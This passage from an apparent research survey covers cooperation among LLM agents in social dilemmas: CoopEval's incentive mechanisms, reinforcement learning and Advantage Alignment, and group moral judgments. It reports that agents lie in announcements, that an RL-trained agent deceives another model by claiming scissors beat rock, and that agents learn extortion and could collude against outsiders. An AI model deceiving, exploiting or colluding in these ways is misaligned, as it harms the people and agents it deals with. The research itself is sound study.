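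The MoralSim figures fit this pattern loosely. Its three reasoning models cooperated 23% of the time on average in the moral versions, compared with 50% for the other six. But the models also differ in many other ways, and o3-mini cooperated more than two of the non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which come from the same developer, differ by only seven percentage points.

The gap closes in newer models because the non-reasoning models have stopped cooperating too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. In games played only once, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Switching off reasoning in Gemini 3 Flash, which is the cleanest comparison, did not make it cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all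 their models on written-out reasoning, whether or not the finished model displays any.

GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but its cooperation did not always reflect generosity. In some cases it correctly identified defection as the better move, then picked its move at random to "stay unpredictable".

These agents also had instructions to maximise their own points. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction, so the result is better evidence of competence and obedience than of what the models would do without that goal. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the result doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 behave.

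### Four ways to change the incentives

*CoopEval* mainly tests whether changing the rules can make cooperation the higher-scoring choice for agents that aim only to maximize their own score. Tewolde and colleagues compared four rule changes. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the room-booking example (3, 2, 1 and 0).

**Repetition** lets a partner retaliate. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a match lasts five rounds on average. Suppose each agent responds to a defection by defecting from then on. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 × 5 = 10 points on average, while one that defects at once earns 7, with 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the four rounds that follow on average.

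**Reputation** lets agents punish a defector they have never met. Agents change partners every round but see how their new partner behaved recently, so an agent that defects loses the goodwill of its later partners. However, an agent that defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself, so a fuller version of the game also shows how the partner's earlier partners behaved.

A **mediator** is a third party to which agents can delegate their decision. Its plan is public. For example, the mediator might cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent then gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. If its partner doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting.

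A **contract** attaches payments to actions. Suppose the agents agree that anyone who holds a spare room pays the other 2 points. An agent that holds a spare while its partner shows restraint now gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the partner gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both hold spares, the payments cancel and each gets 1. An agent therefore gets 2 for restraint and 1 for hoarding, whatever the other does.

For the last two, mediators and contracts, each agent proposed terms, the group voted, and the agents then played under the winning proposal, which they could still decline to use. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the games were a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other may keep the returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. Every combination of models played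 three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models that score well become more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply replicator dynamics to reputation.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
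|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Game theory does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable under all four mechanisms if the fuller version of reputation is used and the chance of further rounds is high enough. They note that everyone defecting is also stable under all four, so agents still have to find the better outcome. They suggest that agents can see the effects of some mechanisms more easily than others. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a reputation is a list of past moves that each agent must interpret.

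The agents' behaviour under reputation supports this explanation. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their decisions. When a partner had just defected, they punished it by defecting 80% to 100% of the time, but they did not reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though the incentive to cooperate is weaker then.

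Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies only to these versions of each mechanism. The agents could vote on a contract but had no way to agree on how to interpret a reputation, and a different design might close the gap. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, and many settings have no such enforcer.

The average score can be high even when individual models score very differently. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have scored if every model had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice to the models that still defected.

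Agents mostly explained their choices by referring to their own payoff. Because this kind of cooperation requires no ethical judgment, it does not depend on every developer having trained a model to be kind, which makes it more robust. However, agents could use the same mechanisms to collude against outsiders.

### Lying in a sustainability game

Contracts and mediators bind the agents that accept them, but agents often have only each other's word to rely on. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues tested in June 2026 how far 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini kept their word. Each agent builds up industry and military force for up to 40 turns, and can attack its neighbours in a network to seize their industry. Industry and any military force that isn't offset use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. The prompt also included the false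 claim that green energy could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the loss.

In most versions, agents announced each turn whether they would attack next turn and whom. Bhandary and colleagues counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else. By that measure, 44% of announcements were lies when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% were lies when it allowed it. Most lies were bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of all announcements. Agents promised peace and then attacked in 2% of announcements or fewer.

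The 44% probably overstates deception. Other agents act between the announcement and the attack, so an agent that changes its mind because its target has grown stronger is counted as deceptive. The figure for broken promises of peace could understate it, because it is a share of all announcements and would be low even among treacherous agents if they seldom promised peace. The effect of permission is better evidence because it comes from comparing agents in otherwise similar games. It suggests that many agents held back from misleading others unless the prompt allowed it.

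Announcements reduced the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 40% to 7%, even though some announcements were false. However, attacks rose slightly, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, the biosphere never ran out, but the rate of lying barely changed.

In Bhandary and colleagues' detailed results, when the biosphere started large, agents that could see the remaining stock preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents that could not, apparently because they saw that there was plenty left. Their abstract reports the opposite effect, that information about the biosphere reduced depletion.

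### Whether models recognise the game

Models that defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be repeating a textbook answer. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in this game, and suspect this is because the game is simple or prominent in training text.

One precaution is to rename the actions. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, called them "action_a" and "action_b" and left the words "cooperate" and "defect" out of the prompts used during play. Their agents, running on three small models from 2025, played repeated games in three kinds of tournament. When each agent played only for itself, Qwen3 14B cooperated in 22% of rounds, Phi-4 in 21% and Cogito 14B in 50%. When agents also belonged to competing teams and played both teammates and rivals, the rates rose to 32%, 43% and 55%. Part of that rise may come from agents following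 instructions, because the prompt in the team version set a high group score as a goal.

Relabelling does not settle the objection here, because Tonini and Galke did not also test the usual names. The prompt also kept the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could recognise as easily as the names. A proper test would vary the names and payoffs separately and include payoffs for which the textbook answer is wrong.

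Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models need familiar words to predict how a strategy will play. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time with the original code, 88.0% with the strategies' names and comments removed, and 84.2% with every name in the code replaced by a random string. Smaller models lost more accuracy, with GPT-4.1 nano falling from 82.2% to 68.9%. The stronger models can therefore follow the game's logic without familiar words, although predicting a strategy's moves is different from choosing one's own.

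In MoralSim, GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time in the neutral games and 68% in the moral ones, so it was not applying one memorised answer to every game with the same structure. The moral stories may have given the model a reason to cooperate, or they may have kept it from recognising a game whose standard answer is defection. Testing it on stories of similar length with no ethical content would help to tell these explanations apart.

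The objection has less force against *CoopEval*'s contracts. A model's training data may well have said that defection is the rational choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma and that contracts are a remedy. But to benefit from a contract, the model still had to write terms that fit the game's payoffs or recognise such terms in another agent's proposal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agent did. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time, which suggests that they were working out the terms more than reciting them.

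## Training experiments: cooperation learned by selection and by reinforcement

The agents in the game experiments played with the tendencies their models already had. Other researchers have used the results of play to change the agents. Under selection, the written strategies that score highest survive and new agents learn from them, while the models' weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. Both methods favour whatever succeeds in the game, which in a social dilemma is often selfishness, so cooperation emerges only if the rules or the training method reward it.

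### Indirect reciprocity

In direct reciprocity, an agent helps those who have helped it. In indirect reciprocity, it helps those who have helped others, so a good reputation can bring help even from strangers. The standard test is the donation game. Players meet in random pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that the other receives a larger amount *b*. Everyone ends up richer if everyone donates, but each player does best in the short run by keeping what it has.

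Reputation can make donating worthwhile. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a donation game in which donors and recipients swap roles every round, and a payoff one round later is worth *γ* times as much as the same payoff now. If others give only to players with a clean record, a donor gives up *c* now to secure a benefit *b* in the next round, which is worth *γb* now. Donating is therefore worthwhile when *γb* ≥ *c*. The incentive disappears if everyone knows which round is the last. The last donor has nothing to gain by giving, so the donor before it has nothing to gain either, and so on back to the first round.

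If a record shows only whether an agent gave or refused, an agent that refuses to help a miser looks like a miser itself. The simpler form of reputation in *CoopEval* has the same flaw. The agent would do better to give to everyone, but if enough agents do that, misers prosper again. The remedy is to take into account whom an agent refused, so that only refusing a generous agent damages its reputation. Game theorists have found eight rules that can keep cooperation stable when a reputation is simply good or bad, and all eight treat refusing a miser as justified.

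### Twelve agents over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether agents could develop such rules over several generations without anyone writing them. Each society has 12 agents running on the same model. Before play, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, and the program adds this strategy to the agent's prompt whenever the agent is a donor. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, donors choose how much to give up, and recipients get twice that amount.

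A donor sees what share of the recipient's holdings the recipient gave away in the previous round. It also sees what the agent that received that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds back. At the end of the game, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into strategies of their own. The game then starts again, and a run lasts ten generations.

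The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own units and doesn't mention cooperation. Stingy agents keep more units, so selection favours them unless donors give less to agents with poor records. Vallinder and Hughes say that no two agents meet twice, but this cannot be true for all 12 rounds because each agent has only 11 possible partners. The repeats probably matter little, since a donor's prompt contains no record of the donor's past encounters.

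The highest possible average score is 30,720. If every donor gives everything, each recipient ends the first round with 10 + 20 = 30 units and each donor with none. In the second round, the agents with 30 units give them all away, and their partners receive 60. The amount then doubles every round, reaching 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 after round 12. Half the agents hold that amount and half hold nothing, so the average is 30,720. Agents that receive in the last round have an unfair advantage, so the program runs each generation's game twice, with the roles reversed the second time, and averages the scores.

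Because wealth compounds, small differences in generosity produce large differences in score. The average score is 394 units in a society whose members always give half of their wealth, and 931 in one where they always give 60%.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five societies on each of three models from 2024. Average scores rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not reliably improve with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in several runs they rose and then fell sharply. With GPT-4o, scores fell slightly in all five runs.

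The written strategies changed accordingly. One first-generation Claude strategy opened by giving 40% and then matched the average donation it could see. One from the tenth generation opened with 62%, weighted the recipient's last donation four times as heavily as the one before it, and gave less to any recipient that had donated under 24%. GPT-4o strategies became more cautious. One from the first generation opened with 20%, and one from the tenth with 6%.

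Even with Claude, only three of the five societies became cooperative. Their members gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid ending in mutual defection. If initial generosity made no difference, the two least generous societies would still be the two failures one time in ten, so five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. They report ten more Claude runs in the supplement but do not compare initial generosity with outcomes in those runs.

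### Punishment at a price

In another version of the game, a donor could punish a recipient by spending *x* units to destroy 2*x* of the recipient's units. With this option, Claude societies did better on average, Gemini societies did much worse, and GPT-4o societies changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

Claude agents punished only about four times in 7,200 encounters across five runs, counting both games in each generation. The threat of punishment alone may have kept them generous, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be due to chance.

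*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 11 models in a public goods game with the option of punishment and found a pattern similar to Gemini's. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed level. This does not prove that punishment lowered contributions, because falling contributions can also provoke punishment.

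### Selection or rewriting

Generosity can rise without selection causing it. Newcomers rewrite the survivors' strategies, so a model that habitually makes them more generous would produce the same rise even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. In Claude's best run, selection favoured the more generous agents in only six generations, and the researchers describe the effect as quite weak.

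Repeating the experiment without selection would separate the two causes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this objection to the donation experiment and includes a condition without selection in its own, different experiment.

Shortening the record gave better evidence that reputation mattered. When donors could see only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less in Claude societies, and Gemini's gains disappeared. This fits the theory that a reputation must take into account whom an agent refused. However, donors can also learn from a longer record how generous the whole society is, which may explain the extra cooperation. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds.

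Words may convey a reputation better than a list of moves. Zhu and colleagues had eight models from 2024 and 2025 play a donation game with no fixed end. When only the two agents in an encounter knew its outcome, six of the models never donated, while GPT-4o mini donated in 36% of rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8%.

The researchers then let each recipient broadcast a message judging the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Average cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched on went from never donating to always donating. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents knew what the digits meant. Even with that knowledge, several models cooperated less than they had with messages.

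Nobody selected or trained these agents, so the gossip alone was enough to change their behaviour. In games with a known last round, most of the reasoning models defected despite the gossip, as the theory predicts.

### Selection among hundreds of agents

Reputations are harder to maintain in large, anonymous groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each of whom picks an AI assistant and tells it to act selfishly or for the collective good. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for both attitudes and translated them into code. The simulation runs this code instead of the models to keep the cost down.

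The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. The first was a public goods game. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed to preventing a disaster. In the third, players shared a resource that regrew, like the fishery in GovSim. Each program saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so it could not reward or punish anyone in particular.

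After four games, each user compares scores with another user picked at random, and may switch to that user's model and attitude. If the user scored *s* and the other scored *s*′, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of switching is

1/(1 + e^(*s* − *s*′)).

A user therefore has a 50% chance of copying a peer that scored the same, and a 55% chance of copying one that scored 0.2 higher. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times per setting, for 2,000 generations each time. The table shows the state of the population at the end. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

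| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users took over in the large groups, and welfare collapsed. In the public goods game, much of the difference between small and large groups comes from the rules. The program doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the players, so a player that contributes 1 gets back 2/4 = 0.50 in a group of four but only 2/64 = 0.03 in a group of 64. The player therefore loses almost twice as much by contributing in the larger group.

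Willis and colleagues add that a small group may by chance consist entirely of collective agents, which then do so well that others copy them. If half of all users are collective, a collective user's three partners will all be collective one time in eight. With 63 partners, this practically never happens.

The three models differed in how well groups of their selfish strategies fared. In the public goods game, groups of selfish Gemini strategies still achieved good welfare because the strategies cooperated until near the end. Groups of mostly selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible outcome. The exact shares also depend on how strongly users favour successful peers, but larger groups carried more risk at every strength tested.

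In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues found that the effect of selection also depended on the rules. Selection raised cooperation almost to the maximum under contracts, mediators and repeated play. Without any such mechanism, it eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated.

### Why reinforcement learning makes agents greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025, since revised) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models from 2024 and 2025, each playing against copies of itself.

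Agents play many games, and the method compares the outcome of each action with the average outcome. The difference is the action's advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the partner cooperates 80% of the time, whatever the agent does, the agent averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points per round by cooperating and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 by defecting, so training makes it defect more. Training has the same effect on the partner, and eventually both defect and get 1 point per round.

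Each agent's training wrongly treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, when the partner is also learning. A partner that reliably retaliated would make defection unprofitable, but the untrained models evidently did not retaliate reliably enough. All the models began the Prisoner's Dilemma scoring above the greedy level, then gradually fell to it. The researchers labelled the actions A and B and left out the game's name to make a memorised answer less likely.

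The same thing happened in Trust-and-Split, a game in which the agents talk to each other. Two agents divide ten coins over ten rounds. Each round, both get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them.

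If the agents leave all the coins to the one with the winning hand, it gets 100 points and the other gets none, an average of 50. If both ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. An agent with the losing hand can gain 5 points by asking for everything, but its partner then loses 50. Each agent can expect to win as often as the other, so both would do better over time by leaving the coins to the other when they have the losing hand. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins.

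A simple remedy is to reward each agent for the pair's combined score. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points when paired with each other, but only 17.5 against a greedy agent, which averaged 50.6. Other researchers have trained agents on explicitly moral rewards.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that would cooperate without letting greedy partners exploit them. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which some of them had helped to develop for smaller neural networks. It replaces the agent's advantage in round *t* with

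*C*ₜ = *A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ Σₖ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*ₖ,

where the sum covers every round *k* before round *t*. Training makes the agent's action in round *t* more likely if *C*ₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The parts are as follows:

- *A*ₜ is the agent's own advantage: how much more it earned from round *t* onwards than it did on average in comparable games.
- *B*ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round.
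- The sum measures how well the agent has fared so far. The discount factor *γ*, which is less than 1, gives older rounds less weight.
- *β* sets the strength of the added term. At *β* = 0, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training favours actions that help the partner if the agent has done well so far (a positive sum), and actions that hurt the partner if it has done badly (a negative sum).

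A two-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. Suppose the agent cooperated in round 1. It got 3 if its partner also cooperated and 0 if its partner defected. Measured against the average of 1.5, *A*₁ is either +1.5 or −1.5. (In actual training, *A*₁ would also reflect what the agent earned in round 2.)

Suppose the partner cooperates in round 2. The agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so *A*₂ is −1 or +1, respectively. The partner gets 3 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, so *B*₂ is +1.5 or −1.5, respectively. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the added term is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × *B*₂*A*₁ = 0.81*B*₂*A*₁.

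| Partner in round 1 | Agent in round 2 | Own advantage, *A*₂ | Added term | Total, *C*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | −1 | +1.82 | +0.82 |
| Cooperated | Defects | +1 | −1.82 | −0.82 |
| Defected | Cooperates | −1 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| Defected | Defects | +1 | +1.82 | +2.82 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only *A*₂, so it favours defection whatever happened in round 1. With the added term, training favours cooperation after the partner cooperates and defection after the partner defects, much like tit-for-tat.

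At *β* = 0.5, the total in the first row would be −0.09, and defection would still win. A smaller *β* can work in longer games because the sum covers more rounds. Piche and colleagues used 0.5 for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. If *β* is too large, agents can learn to do badly on purpose, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

### How well the training worked

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, with this method eight times. For Trust-and-Split, the table compares the resulting agents with agents trained on their own rewards ("greedy") and agents trained on combined rewards ("shared-reward").

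| Agent | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared-reward | Shared-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared-reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Shared-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did much better with each other than greedy agents did, and lost little to greedy partners. In one game, one of these agents responded to a greedy request by asking for more, then became generous again once its partner did. The agents' cooperation was strategic, since they took somewhat more than their share from agents trained on a shared reward, which did not retaliate.

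The average score of 41.6 covers eight training runs, two of which ended in greedy behavior. If those two scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Training therefore either worked well or failed, so a developer would need to test each trained agent before relying on it.

The method also failed when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B. All three runs broke down after about 400 training steps, and the model began producing malformed text. They had tuned the settings for Qwen and did not adjust them for Olmo, so better settings might work. The successful results so far all come from the Qwen2.5 family.

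In a further test, a new Qwen agent trained on its own reward against an opponent that did not learn. The agent began to exploit one such opponent, OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, after about 50 training steps. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B had used its reasoning for arithmetic and not to consider whether its partner might be lying. The researchers had set it to low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have exposed the lie. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had a similar result.

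The new agent could not exploit an opponent already trained with Advantage Alignment, and learned to cooperate. This is probably the most useful result for groups of agents with different owners, because one owner's well-trained agent could make cooperation the best choice for agents that learn only from their own rewards.

However, Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training, which rival companies may not share. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by having an agent predict its partner's next move and then estimate what that move would be worth if the two swapped places. The agents, which are not language models, learned to cooperate in two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The estimate makes sense only if both players have the same actions and broadly similar incentives.

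### Learning to cooperate by working out who the partner is

Methods that account for a partner's learning usually make assumptions about how that partner learns. Advantage Alignment assumes that the more a partner expects to gain from an action, the more likely it is to choose that action. Other methods assume a particular learning rule, or divide the agents into fast and slow learners, where the slow learners try to influence the fast ones.

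*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on these assumptions. Its agents are small recurrent neural networks, not language models, and are trained from scratch on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Like language models, they can adapt to what has happened so far in a game without changing their weights.

Each agent trains on its own reward in games of 100 rounds. Half its games are against another learning agent, and half are against simple players with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent has to work out which kind of player it faces from the partner's moves. Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other.

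Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages to find out why:

1. They trained an agent against the fixed players only. It learned to identify a strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion: it used the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. With one training method, the extorting agent averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point that each player gets from joint cooperation.
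3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more within a game, and training then made that cooperation habitual.

Two variations support this explanation. Agents ended up defecting when they were told which player they faced, and so no longer needed to infer it, and also when they trained only against another learning agent. The outcome still depended somewhat on the training method. A standard method led to cooperation in the full mixture of partners, but when it was used to train the two extorting agents, they moved towards cooperation and sometimes fell back into defection.

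Weis and colleagues expect the approach to suit large language models, which already adapt in context and have trained on varied behaviour. The experiments by Piche and colleagues give reason for caution, because language models with these same traits still became greedy when they trained against copies of themselves. Adding earlier versions of the agent as partners did not prevent this when *β* was zero. These results do not rule out the approach, however, because earlier versions of one agent are much less varied than players with random strategies. A direct test would train language models on their own rewards against similarly varied players.

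## Moral dilemmas judged alone and in discussion

An agent that cooperates in a game may only be pursuing its own payoff. In experiments with moral dilemmas, researchers ask agents directly for an ethical judgment, either alone or after discussing the case, with no reward for either answer. In the main experiment of this type, discussion made all six models more willing to accept directly harming one person to save others. The researchers call this shift the utilitarian boost.

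### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians judge acts by their effect on everyone's total welfare, which favours saving the five in both cases. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, and many object to the push because it uses the man as a means of stopping the trolley.

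Psychologists class the footbridge case as a personal dilemma, because the harm is hands-on, and the switch case as an impersonal one. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas of both types. In one example, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, and the doctor has no legal way to stop it. In the personal version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient; in the impersonal one, pressing a hospital override that will automatically kill the patient.

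### The utilitarian boost

Keshmirian and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025. In the solo condition, a model wrote an argument about a moral dilemma and rated the act in it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three agents discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to seek consensus. Each agent then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

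The researchers estimated the effect of the group as a shift *β* in the log-odds of a higher rating:

log(odds in a group) = log(odds alone) + *β*.

In personal dilemmas, *β* was 0.594, so discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 (e^0.594). An agent with a 20% chance of rating an act above 4 when alone would have about a 31% chance after discussion. Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Later figures on Keshmirian and colleagues' conference poster are similar, at 0.635 for personal dilemmas and −0.023 for impersonal ones.

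| Model | Shift in log-odds | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1's shift was significant in triads but not in pairs. Across all models, pairs and triads did not differ significantly, so GPT-4.1's result is little evidence that larger groups shift more.

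In one conversation, two agents discussed whether a parent may choose which of two children to hand over for an enemy doctor's fatal experiments, when both would die if the parent refused. The agents started with ratings of 2 and 3. They praised and repeated each other's points, taking turns raising their ratings until both reached 6, and one then privately gave a 7. The instruction to seek a consensus can explain why the two ratings converged, but not why they converged above both starting ratings.

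The agents may have become more lenient without becoming more utilitarian. In this conversation, they came to favour "empathy and understanding rather than strict moral judgment" towards the parent. The rating rises whether agents sympathise with someone in a terrible position or believe that the best outcome justifies the harm. Longer reflection could also raise ratings without peer influence. Keshmirian and colleagues ran a control in which a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning, but their poster does not report the result.

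### Consequences, norms and inaction

An agent might approve of the push because it gives more weight to the five lives, gives less weight to the rule against killing, or is less reluctant to act at all. A questionnaire called CNI (for consequences, norms and inaction) separates these reasons by varying whether acting or not acting has the better outcome, and which one follows a moral norm. The table shows whether an agent that cared about only one of the three would approve of acting.

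| Scenario | Cares only about consequences | Cares only about norms | Always prefers inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting is best and follows the norm | yes | yes | no |
| Acting is best but breaks the norm | yes | no | no |
| Not acting is best and follows the norm | no | no | no |
| Not acting is best but breaks the norm | no | yes | no |

The footbridge matches only the scenario in which acting is best but breaks a norm, so it cannot reveal which concern has changed.

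On average across the six models, groups became significantly more favourable only to acts that had the best outcome and broke no norm. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, but more respect for norms or less reluctance to act would have the same effect in that scenario. The result was also only just significant (*p* = 0.045).

People also become more utilitarian in groups, as Keshmirian found in earlier doctoral research. CNI questionnaire studies of human groups attribute the change mainly to greater sensitivity to consequences, while respect for norms and reluctance to act stay about the same. People in groups also feel less anxious, perhaps because they share responsibility for the decision. The language models' arguments became more emotionally neutral in groups, but this change in wording does not show that the models felt relief.

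No single mechanism explains the behaviour of all the models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a norm when the benefit was high. Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable even to some decisions with the worst overall outcome, which is more consistent with leniency than with utilitarianism. According to the poster, Gemma 3 became more utilitarian only within moral norms, and Qwen2.5 barely changed outside personal dilemmas.

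The evidence for what causes the boost is weaker than the evidence that it occurs. Keshmirian and colleagues also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separates instrumental harm (accepting harm to some for a greater good) from impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone). They report in the preprint that groups scored higher on impartial beneficence, but their table lists lower scores for five of the six models. Reversing the table's signs would make those five scores match the text, but it would also mean that the same models became less willing to accept instrumental harm, which is hard to reconcile with the boost.

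### Asking the same question backwards

A change in ratings is harder to interpret if the ratings also depend heavily on wording. *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3. The models rated their agreement with 90 statements about instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, first alone and then in groups of six that talked for four rounds. The prompt described the agents as part of a group even when they answered alone, so the comparison isolates the effect of interaction.

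The researchers gave each statement a double-inverted version, which reverses both the claim and the answer scale. One original statement approves of causing people extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions. The inverted version approves of letting the millions keep suffering rather than causing that pain. A score of 2 means "disagree" on the original and "agree" on the inverted version, so an agent that opposes the experiment should score 2 on both. The approach builds on *Do No Harm*, a LessWrong forum post reporting that a model's answers shifted when dilemmas focused on inaction instead of action.

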